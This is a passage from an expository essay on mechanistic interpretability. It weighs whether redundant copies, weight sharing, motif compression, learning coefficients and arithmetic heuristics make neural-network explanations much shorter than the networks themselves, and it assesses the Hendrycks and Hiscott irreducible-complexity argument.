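In the Gemma results, the nine stored layers have 0.99 billion weights, and the rank-512 corrections for both passes add 0.61 billion. The second pass therefore adds about 60% as many weights as a separate set of nine layers would. Accuracy was lower with smaller corrections. In versions that Bae and colleagues trained further so that the models could stop early on easy tokens, accuracy was 54.0% with no corrections, 55.2% with 0.31 billion extra weights and 56.2% with 0.61 billion, compared with 57.3% for the full-size model.

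Larger models may shrink less when similar parts share a description. In Zhussip and colleagues' smallest model, which has 110 million weights, removing two-thirds of the attention weights raised average accuracy from 33.5% to 33.7%. In their largest, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They suggest that larger models benefit more from differences between layers, but the evidence is weak because they tested only three sizes, all below a billion weights.

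### What retraining hides

Only the last two rows of the table describe the weights of an existing network. Bae and colleagues trained every weight in their model, including the templates, and used the full-size model as a teacher in the 60-billion-token runs. This produced a new network with similar scores. It might do the indirect object task with different heads or a different algorithm, so its short description may not describe Gemma 2B.

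Retraining also changes performance even without sharing. Bae and colleagues halved another model, TinyLlama, and the halved version scored higher than the original. But 60 billion tokens of further training alone raised the full-size TinyLlama from 43.3% to 47.4%. Further training on a public dataset lowered the original Gemma's score from 61.7% to 58.6%, the figure Bae and colleagues use for comparison. The version with rank-512 corrections scores 3.3 points below the original Gemma that Google released.

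*Basis Sharing* gives the clearest example of how retraining can hide a poor shared description of the original weights. Making all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B share one set of directions and halving the number of weights raised perplexity from 5.68 to 85.24. Brief fine-tuning with small low-rank corrections lowered it to 11.64.

Without retraining, sharing yields modest savings. Attention weights make up a roughly estimated sixth of Llama 3.1 8B, based on its dimensions, so removing 20% of them shrinks the model by about 3%. In LLaMA-7B, most of the saving doesn't depend on similarity between layers. Compressing each layer separately, by dropping its weakest directions, gives a perplexity of 7.94. Sharing between pairs of layers lowers this to 7.74 at the same size, which avoids about a tenth of the rise in perplexity caused by compression.

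Compression also did more damage on other text. *Basis Sharing* chose its directions using samples from WikiText-2, the dataset used to measure the perplexities above. On a second dataset, the same compression raised perplexity from 8.35 to 17.35.

Later methods improve on these figures but lead to much the same conclusion. *CoSpaDi* (2025) also shares a dictionary between layers, but each column of a matrix uses only a few of its entries. It did substantially better than *Basis Sharing* with the same groups of layers when removing 20% to 40% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. *Learning Fine-grained Parameter Sharing via Sparse Tensor Decomposition* (2024) shares neurons between MLPs. Combined with retraining at 3 bits per weight, this shrank Gemma-2-2B eightfold, and the compressed model predicted text markedly better than the same model at 2 bits per weight. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression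 via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reproduced the *Basis Sharing* results on Llama 2-7B. It points out that the layers store the directions once but still apply them separately, so sharing shortens the description of the weights without removing the repeated computation.

### Keys share better than outputs

Sharing a description works better for some kinds of matrix than for others. When *Basis Sharing* compressed the key matrices of layers 9 and 10 in LLaMA2-7B together, the error was 7% lower than when it compressed them separately at the same size. Compressing them together also reduced the error for query and value matrices. For the output matrices, which determine what the heads write, the error was 15% higher.

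This more likely comes from the method than from what the heads do. The method looks for common directions on the input side of each matrix. The key, query and value matrices take their input from the shared residual stream, but an output matrix takes its input from its own layer's heads, whose internal coordinates are arbitrary. Two layers could therefore write exactly the same things and still have no input directions in common. If the result did reflect what the heads do, a description of several heads could share the part about where they look but would need a separate part for what they write.

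Zhussip and colleagues also found output matrices harder to share, in models trained from scratch, where training could have lined up the coordinates. They conclude that output matrices have more specialized roles, but their evidence is mixed. In the smallest model, at the same 50% saving, leaving the output matrices unshared gave better accuracy and better perplexity on one dataset, but slightly worse perplexity on another.

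### Building weights from repeated blocks

Sharing can also happen at a much finer scale. In *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide all of a network's weights into small blocks and allow only a limited number of different blocks, called motifs. After each training step, their method picks motifs at random from the current blocks, adds one that is all zeros, and replaces every block with the nearest motif.

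If a network has m blocks of s weights each, k motifs and q bits per weight, its description takes at most

k × s × q + m × ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits, plus a constant.

The first term describes the motifs, and the second specifies which motif goes where. Every block must match its template exactly, so this is a template code without deviations.

| Model | Setting | Times shorter | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
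| Tiny-ViT (images) | Original, 32 bits per weight | 1 | 86.6% |
| | Blocks of 2 weights | 3.0 | 87.0% |
| | Blocks of 4 weights | 5.5 | 85.9% |
| | No motifs, 4 bits per weight | 8 | 86.9% |
| SmolLM2-360M (language) | Original, 32 bits per weight | 1 | Perplexity 9.55 |
| | Blocks of 2 weights | 2.4 | Perplexity 9.86 |
| | Blocks of 4 weights | 4.4 | Perplexity 15.38 |
| | No motifs, 8 bits per weight | 4 | Perplexity 10.89 |

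In the rows with blocks, the number of motifs is 5% of the number of blocks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained Tiny-ViT from scratch and fine-tuned SmolLM2 from its released weights.

These figures are weak evidence about copied mechanisms. A block of two or four weights is far smaller than a head, and pairs of numbers can repeat in networks with no repeated mechanisms. Simple rounding, which reuses no blocks, shortened the description of Tiny-ViT more than the motifs did at similar accuracy, so much of the saving may come from removing precision the network didn't need.

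With blocks of two, SmolLM2 has 180 million blocks and 9 million motifs, so each block needs a 24-bit address. The addresses take about 4.3 billion bits and the motifs only 0.6 billion. As with the small circuits of single connections, locations take most of the bits when the copied unit is tiny. The true length is probably somewhat lower than the formula gives, because some motifs occur much more often than others and could have shorter addresses. In one Tiny-ViT run, the share of blocks that used the most common tenth of the motifs rose from 22% to 35% during training.

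The method produces a different network instead of compressing a finished one, as its inventors say. The evidence for finished networks is less direct. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimated that the weights of 100 pretrained image models are algorithmically simpler than random ones, especially in their leading binary digits. This suggests that training creates some regularity, though not necessarily in the form of copies.

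### Counting the directions that matter

Sharing does the least harm when the network is insensitive to the errors that sharing introduces. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing as Graph Coloring for Structured Compression* therefore decides which layers to group by looking for directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by Sumio Watanabe, uses the same idea to measure complexity without a template.

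Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure for a trained network. Consider all settings of the weights close to the trained one whose loss is less than ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It takes more bits to pick out a smaller region, and each time the tolerance ε halves, the number of bits grows by λ.

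If the network has d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters. For two weights, λ is 1 when the loss is w₁² + w₂², but only ¼ when the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, because either weight can change without raising the loss while the other is zero. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights drift at random near the trained setting and averaging how much the loss rises.

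### Two neurons that do the same thing

Suppose two neurons apply the same function s to the same input x, with the same input weight w. Their combined output is

a₁ s(wx) + a₂ s(wx) = (a₁ + a₂) s(wx).

With w fixed, raising a₁ by 0.1 and lowering a₂ by 0.1 doesn't change the loss, which depends only on their sum. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the rule that, in simple cases like this one, λ is half the number of directions that change the loss. Each duplicate neuron adds a weight, but it also adds a direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss. There is therefore only one direction that does change it, whether the network has one neuron, two or a hundred, and λ is ½ in each case.

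In a real network, the two neurons have separate input weights, w₁ and w₂, which happen to be equal. The following calculation is an illustration that assumes a smooth, curved s, a squared-error loss, and positive a₁ and a₂. Let u be a small change in a₁ + a₂, let v be a small change in the average of w₁ and w₂ (weighted by a₁ and a₂), and let t be a small difference between w₁ and w₂. If the weighted average stays put, the effects of moving one input weight up and the other down cancel to first order, so the output changes only in proportion to t². The loss squares this, and after rescaling it behaves like

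u² + v² + t⁴.

The three terms contribute ½, ½ and ¼ to the coefficient, so λ is 1¼. A single neuron has only u and v, so its λ is 1. Two unrelated neurons would normally have a λ of 2. An exact copy therefore adds a quarter as much to λ as an unrelated neuron does.

A theorem by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, translates this into bits. They prove that there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with a code that already knows the true distribution of the data, is

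λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where n is the number of data points and m is a whole number that is 1 in the example. The theorem assumes independent data from a distribution that the model can represent exactly. With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term gives about 5 bits for the copy and 20 for an unrelated neuron.

This supports counting copies at less than their full length in an explanation that only has to reproduce the intact model's outputs. A copy adds little to the description because any division of the work between the neurons gives the same outputs, so the description doesn't have to specify the division. An explanation that covers ablations does have to specify it. With a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.1, ablating the first neuron removes 90% of the output, whereas with 0.5 each it removes half. The intact outputs and the coefficient are the same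 in both cases, so predicting the effect of an ablation requires one more number.

A network can have a low coefficient without containing copies, because free directions also come from neurons whose output the network doesn't use and from backups that are completely idle in the intact model.

### From neurons to heads and whole models

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured this coefficient for individual heads by varying only one head's weights at a time. They used a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads and a head that matches brackets, had low coefficients. Heads that had memorized many common sequences of tokens had higher ones. This ranking agrees with intuition about how long a description of each head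 would be.

Two of the heads were induction heads, and their coefficients on general text were almost identical at the end of training. On computer code, however, one head's coefficient was clearly higher. Ablations also showed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and symbols, while the other mattered more for ordinary language. Two heads can therefore be equally complex and of the same general type without being copies of each other on every kind of text.

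Adding up the coefficients of separate heads also doesn't give the length of an explanation. In the two-neuron example, each neuron has a λ of 1 when the other stays fixed, but their joint coefficient is 1¼ rather than 2. The reduction of ¾ comes from the duplication. Measuring two heads separately and then together would be a direct way to estimate the reduction for a copied head. But this would require accurate values, and the researchers trust only the order of their estimates, because nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer.

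Independent experiments give some support to the estimates for whole models. Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many points in training, using methods such as rounding the weights, and recorded how much compression each model could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress, and for rounding the relationship was linear over much of training. The experiments did not test whether redundant copies explain this relationship.

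The coefficient also depends on the loss used to define it. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that the standard theory is not fully suited to studying a network's internals and proposes a "behavioral loss" for counting the parameters that matter to the computation.

### An upper bound

Like any explicit code, a compressed model gives an upper bound on description length. LLaMA-7B can be described with four-fifths of its original number of weights if perplexity on WikiText-2 is allowed to rise by about 2. Reproducing the original weights exactly would also require storing the remaining errors. The retrained Gemma can be described with 1.60 billion numbers plus the vocabulary weights, but this gives no upper bound for the network before retraining.

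These results don't rule out a shorter description, because each method can find only certain kinds of repetition. For example, *Basis Sharing* stores separate coefficients for every layer, even if the layers are identical. For two identical square matrices, sharing saves only a quarter of the numbers that two separate compressions at the same rank would take, while a template would save half. With 32 identical matrices, sharing saves 48% and a template would save 97%. The dictionary in *Share Your Attention* could store exact copies once, but it works on raw weights, so it would miss copies with different internal coordinates. The theorem about the learning coefficient also gives only an upper bound.

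The bounds also apply only to the performance that the researchers measured, which did not include how the compressed models respond to ablations.

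## What each count implies for the claim that networks are irreducibly complex

The irreducible-complexity argument commonly has three steps:

1. A faithful account of a network has to mention many components.
2. The number of components grows with the size of the network.
3. So no faithful account is much shorter than the network.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue along these lines in the AI Frontiers article. They compare advanced AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights that far. They also argue that compression loses edge cases, which no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity deals with these cases, and risks often arise in them.

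Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made a similar argument in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They expect the learned rules to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cover many cases and a vast number cover only a few cases each.

The third step follows from the first two only if each component adds about as much to the explanation as it does to the network. If we count components, this is true by definition, because every component adds one. If we count the algorithm once, it is false for copies, and a network with many parts can have a short explanation. If we count bits, whether it is true depends on how far the copies deviate from their template and how much error the explanation may contain.

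### More circuits, same behaviour

The second step is weaker than it looks, because a network can gain components without doing anything new. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute logic gates. The networks were small enough to search for every circuit that reproduced a gate perfectly and every valid interpretation of each. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five takes a network with one output from 10 connections to 40. With that change, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Both figures are probably too low, since the search skipped the densest circuits.

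*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports the same trend in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with a unique circuit. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits.

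These studies count explanations rather than the components in an explanation. Having 910,000 valid explanations to choose from doesn't make any of them longer, and specifying one takes only about 20 bits. The studies do show that the structure researchers can find in a network may multiply while its task stays the same.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran the search method ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

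The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, so a component count implies that copying rare tokens takes longer to explain. But connections found in only one frequency band's circuit also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed advantages of one or two percentage points, and they did not look for specialization inside a component.

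### Different circuits are not always copies

Several circuits for one behaviour may run different algorithms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can do the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the resulting sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every sentence right and shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set and 11 appeared in all of them.

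Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads because the circuits are already active in the intact model. But they do not behave like two spare copies joined by an OR, since removing the first set of connections from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remain. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the damaged network disrupts it.

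The smallest circuit they found has three connections. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output, and gets 86.7% of sentences right. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the words it attends to. The three connections probably give the head no information about where to attend, so it attends evenly to every word. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. If that is right, this circuit reaches the answer without finding the remaining name and copying it, so merging it with the name movers would be a mistake.

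A network can also look more redundant than it is when its answer is easy to change, because several unrelated small changes may each be enough to change it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests a model on two-step riddles, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar, both from *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the intermediate step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the change alone. Those 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for its original answer, but only 4 of the other 13. The cutoff for a modest preference was chosen after some of the results were in.

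Counting the algorithm once requires a way to tell when two circuits run the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if and only if the families of circuits that could implement them are at least approximately equivalent.

Sometimes networks do share an algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks previously thought to use different algorithms for addition with remainders all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In networks with more than one hidden layer, or with trainable representations of the input numbers, the number of features needed grows only with the logarithm of the number that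 the sum is divided by. Widening such a network would add neurons without requiring a new algorithm.

### How much copies can save

Suppose, generously, that each of the seven classes of head in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit is a set of copies. Describing 7 classes instead of 26 heads reduces the number of components by a factor of 3.7. The number of bits falls by at most the same factor, and may fall by much less. The illustration below uses 8 bits per weight and the made-up correlations from the template code, and omits the heads' locations and classes, which take fewer than 200 bits.

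| How the heads match their class template | Length of all 26 heads | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 40.9 million bits | 1 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 36.4 million bits | 1.1 |
| Correlation 0.99 | 30.3 million bits | 1.3 |
| Exact copies | 11.0 million bits | 3.7 |

Allowing more error shortens the explanation. If it may be wrong by 14% of a typical weight, it can omit the deviations of copies with a correlation of 0.99, and the 26 heads take about 3.9 million bits. That is about ten times shorter than the full description, but copying accounts for a factor of only 3.7. The rest comes from describing every head less precisely, which would shorten the description just as much if no two heads were alike.

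A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte. After a 3.7-fold saving, a factor of about 270 million remains. Even if all 144 heads in GPT-2 small were copies of a single head, the saving on heads would be 144-fold. Copying alone could close the gap only if the terabyte consisted of a billion copies of one kilobyte-sized mechanism.

One circuit in a small model is weak evidence of how redundant the largest models are, and they could contain far more repetition. But even if removing repetition made the explanation a hundred times shorter, it would still be ten gigabytes long. In models that are already trained, sharing weights between layers has so far removed only about a fifth of the weights with a tolerable loss of performance.

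Whether redundancy refutes the irreducible-complexity argument therefore depends on how short a "much shorter" explanation has to be. Exact copies could be enough to refute the argument if a quarter of the length counts, but they hardly matter if the explanation has to fit in a paragraph.

Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study how components are organised rather than study them one by one. The finding is also some evidence against the premise that every component adds its full size to the explanation, although a network can still work without a layer for reasons other than redundant copies.

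### Many rules from a few families

Much of a network may consist of many different rules of the same general kind, rather than copies of one mechanism or unrelated mechanisms. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, their study of how Llama3-8B answers prompts like "226 − 68 =". They measured each neuron's importance by replacing its activation with the one from a different calculation. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to get most answers right.

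They then looked at which calculations activated each neuron. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one simple rule, or heuristic, of five types:

- Range: a number is between two limits, such as 150 and 180.
- Remainder: a number leaves a certain remainder, such as being even.
- Digit pattern: a number has certain digits in certain places.
- Equal operands: the two numbers in the calculation are the same.
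- Several results: the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers (division only).

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For example, take 226 − 68 = 158. A rule for results between 150 and 180 favours 31 numbers. Adding a rule for results ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 leaves only 158. A second copy of the first rule would favour the same 31 numbers more strongly but would not rule out any more answers.

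Ablation can nevertheless make these heuristics look like backups for one another. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the calculations it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell no further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Although the model often succeeds without one of its heuristics, an explanation that describes only one leaves out what the others contribute.

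A template code can still describe such rules briefly, because it describes each type only once. The remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues tested have 83 possible settings, so specifying one takes about 6 bits. Digit patterns have at most about 1,300, so specifying one takes about 10. As a rough illustration, if each neuron needs 15 bits for the rule's type, its setting and the number it applies to, plus 8 bits for the neuron's location, the 3,200 neurons for one operation take about 74,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. At 8 bits per weight, their weights take about 315 million bits, over 4,000 times as many.

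This saves far more length than GPT-2's copied heads did, but most of the saving comes from a loose tolerance. A neuron counts as following a rule if the rule covers at least 60% of the calculations that activate it most. The labels also leave out how strongly the neuron responds, which matters for predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the calculations the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics, on average, than those it got right, but those heuristics together raised the right answer's logit by less. The nine-kilobyte list would therefore be a poor guide to the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott care about. It is also nine times as long as their kilobyte, though it covers only one operation on small whole numbers.

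### Are the rules really separate?

Later work suggests that some of these rules have more in common than their labels imply. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected over 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions. An explanation can therefore describe these neurons once for all three formats.

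In Llama-3-8B, about 78% of the labels that these shared neurons received for symbolic addition came from three families: digit patterns, remainders and ranges of the result. But only 54% of the shared addition neurons had the same set of families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Naganna and colleagues emphasise that the sets mostly overlapped, but a template code still has to describe the remaining differences as deviations or allow a tolerance that covers them.

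Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism that different tasks share. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the internal state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so an explanation that treated these as four skills would describe the same mechanism four times.

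The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which tracks the sum as a wave that repeats every 2, 5 or 10, for example. This may explain some of the heuristics. A neuron whose wave repeats every 10 could respond most to results ending in 8, and someone looking at it alone would label it a digit pattern. Neurons for other final digits would follow the same wave, shifted. Their descriptions could then share a formula and differ only in an angle, as with the neurons that add with remainders.

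It is too early to conclude that the whole bag of heuristics reduces to waves. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for waves and argued that it covered only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe numbers as points on a helix, which combines several waves, but they could not isolate the step that turns two numbers into their sum. They also warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. If a shared formula emerges, it will shorten the description of these neurons even though none of them are exact copies.

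### Stored facts

Explanations of stored facts are harder to shorten, because the facts share a format but differ in content. A language model that stores the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball may use the same mechanism to retrieve every other athlete's sport. An explanation can describe that mechanism once, but it must still list each athlete's sport.

Suppose a model can recall which of 16 sports each of a million athletes played, where all 16 are equally common and an athlete's name doesn't help predict the sport. Even if the reader already has the list of athletes, specifying their sports takes 4 bits per athlete, or 500 kilobytes in total. Finding more copies of the recall mechanism would not reduce this figure, but finding a pattern in the facts would, for instance if most of the athletes from one country played the same sport.

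The heavy-tailed version of the irreducible-complexity argument is most convincing here, because rare facts and exceptions are numerous and knowing some of them does not help much with the others.

The explanation can be shorter if it refers to an encyclopedia the reader already has. It then needs only a statement that the model recalls the sport given there and a list of the athletes for whom the model is wrong. In algorithmic information theory, its length is the conditional complexity of the facts given the encyclopedia. The facts still take just as much space, but in the encyclopedia rather than the explanation. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know how the model works.

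### Would a short explanation mean a smaller model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could explain a model, this "might suggest" that the model could be much simpler and orders of magnitude more efficient. They doubt that such a paragraph exists because such large models seem to be necessary.

The inference is partly sound. If an explanation predicts everything a model does and needs no outside knowledge, someone could in principle turn it into a program of about the same length that does the same job. But a short program can still be slow. The computer has to run a shared mechanism in every layer that uses it, and turning AlphaZero's short training program into the finished network means repeating the training.

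Most explanations also rely on what the reader knows. The three-step algorithm for the indirect object task fits into a paragraph, but its first step is to find all the names. A person can do that without further instructions. A program that replaced GPT-2 small on this task would need some way to recognise names, and that could take far more space than the three steps.

The existence of a smaller network also does not mean that training would find it. Singh and colleagues' transformer, for example, learned more slowly with one induction head than with eight. The larger network may be easier to train even if a smaller one could do the job after training.

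Engineers regularly shrink models, so the conclusion that models could be smaller is not absurd. A billionfold reduction with no loss of ability would be surprising, though. The objection therefore counts against a paragraph meant to explain everything a frontier model does, but not against one about a single behaviour, which could be accurate without making the rest of the model unnecessary.

### Explanations as long as the network

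Another response is to accept that a full explanation would be about as long as the network but argue that it would still be useful, because nobody has to read all of it. VPD's decomposition needs only about 2% of its subcomponents for an average token, so someone asking about one prediction could read a small part of it. The raw weights are at least as short as such an explanation, but a reader can't tell which part of them to read.

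On this view, the length that a copy adds to the explanation matters less than how much more a person has to learn. A reader who has understood one name mover can recognise the next, even if describing its weights exactly would take another million bits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept part of this. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They consider a description at that level useful even though it is far shorter than the network and omits most of its detail. They disagree with mechanistic interpretability partly over whether useful explanations have to be built up from components.

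But usefulness depends partly on length. A table of every possible input and its output would be perfectly faithful, but it would be far longer than the network and help no one. A long explanation is useful only if the part that answers a given question is short and easy to find.

Reading only part of a network is also risky when the rest can interfere. For example, VPD's short list of six subcomponents for "The princess lost" failed once the other subcomponents changed.

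This approach has the hardest time with questions about what a model will never do. If an engineer deletes a harmful behaviour, showing that no backup remains means checking every component that might produce it, so the length of the full explanation matters again. A computer could read much of that explanation, as ARC intends for its own explanations. Copies would make the work easier than a million separate rules or facts, which would each need a separate check, because one analysis could cover all the copies once the computer had bounded the effects of their deviations.
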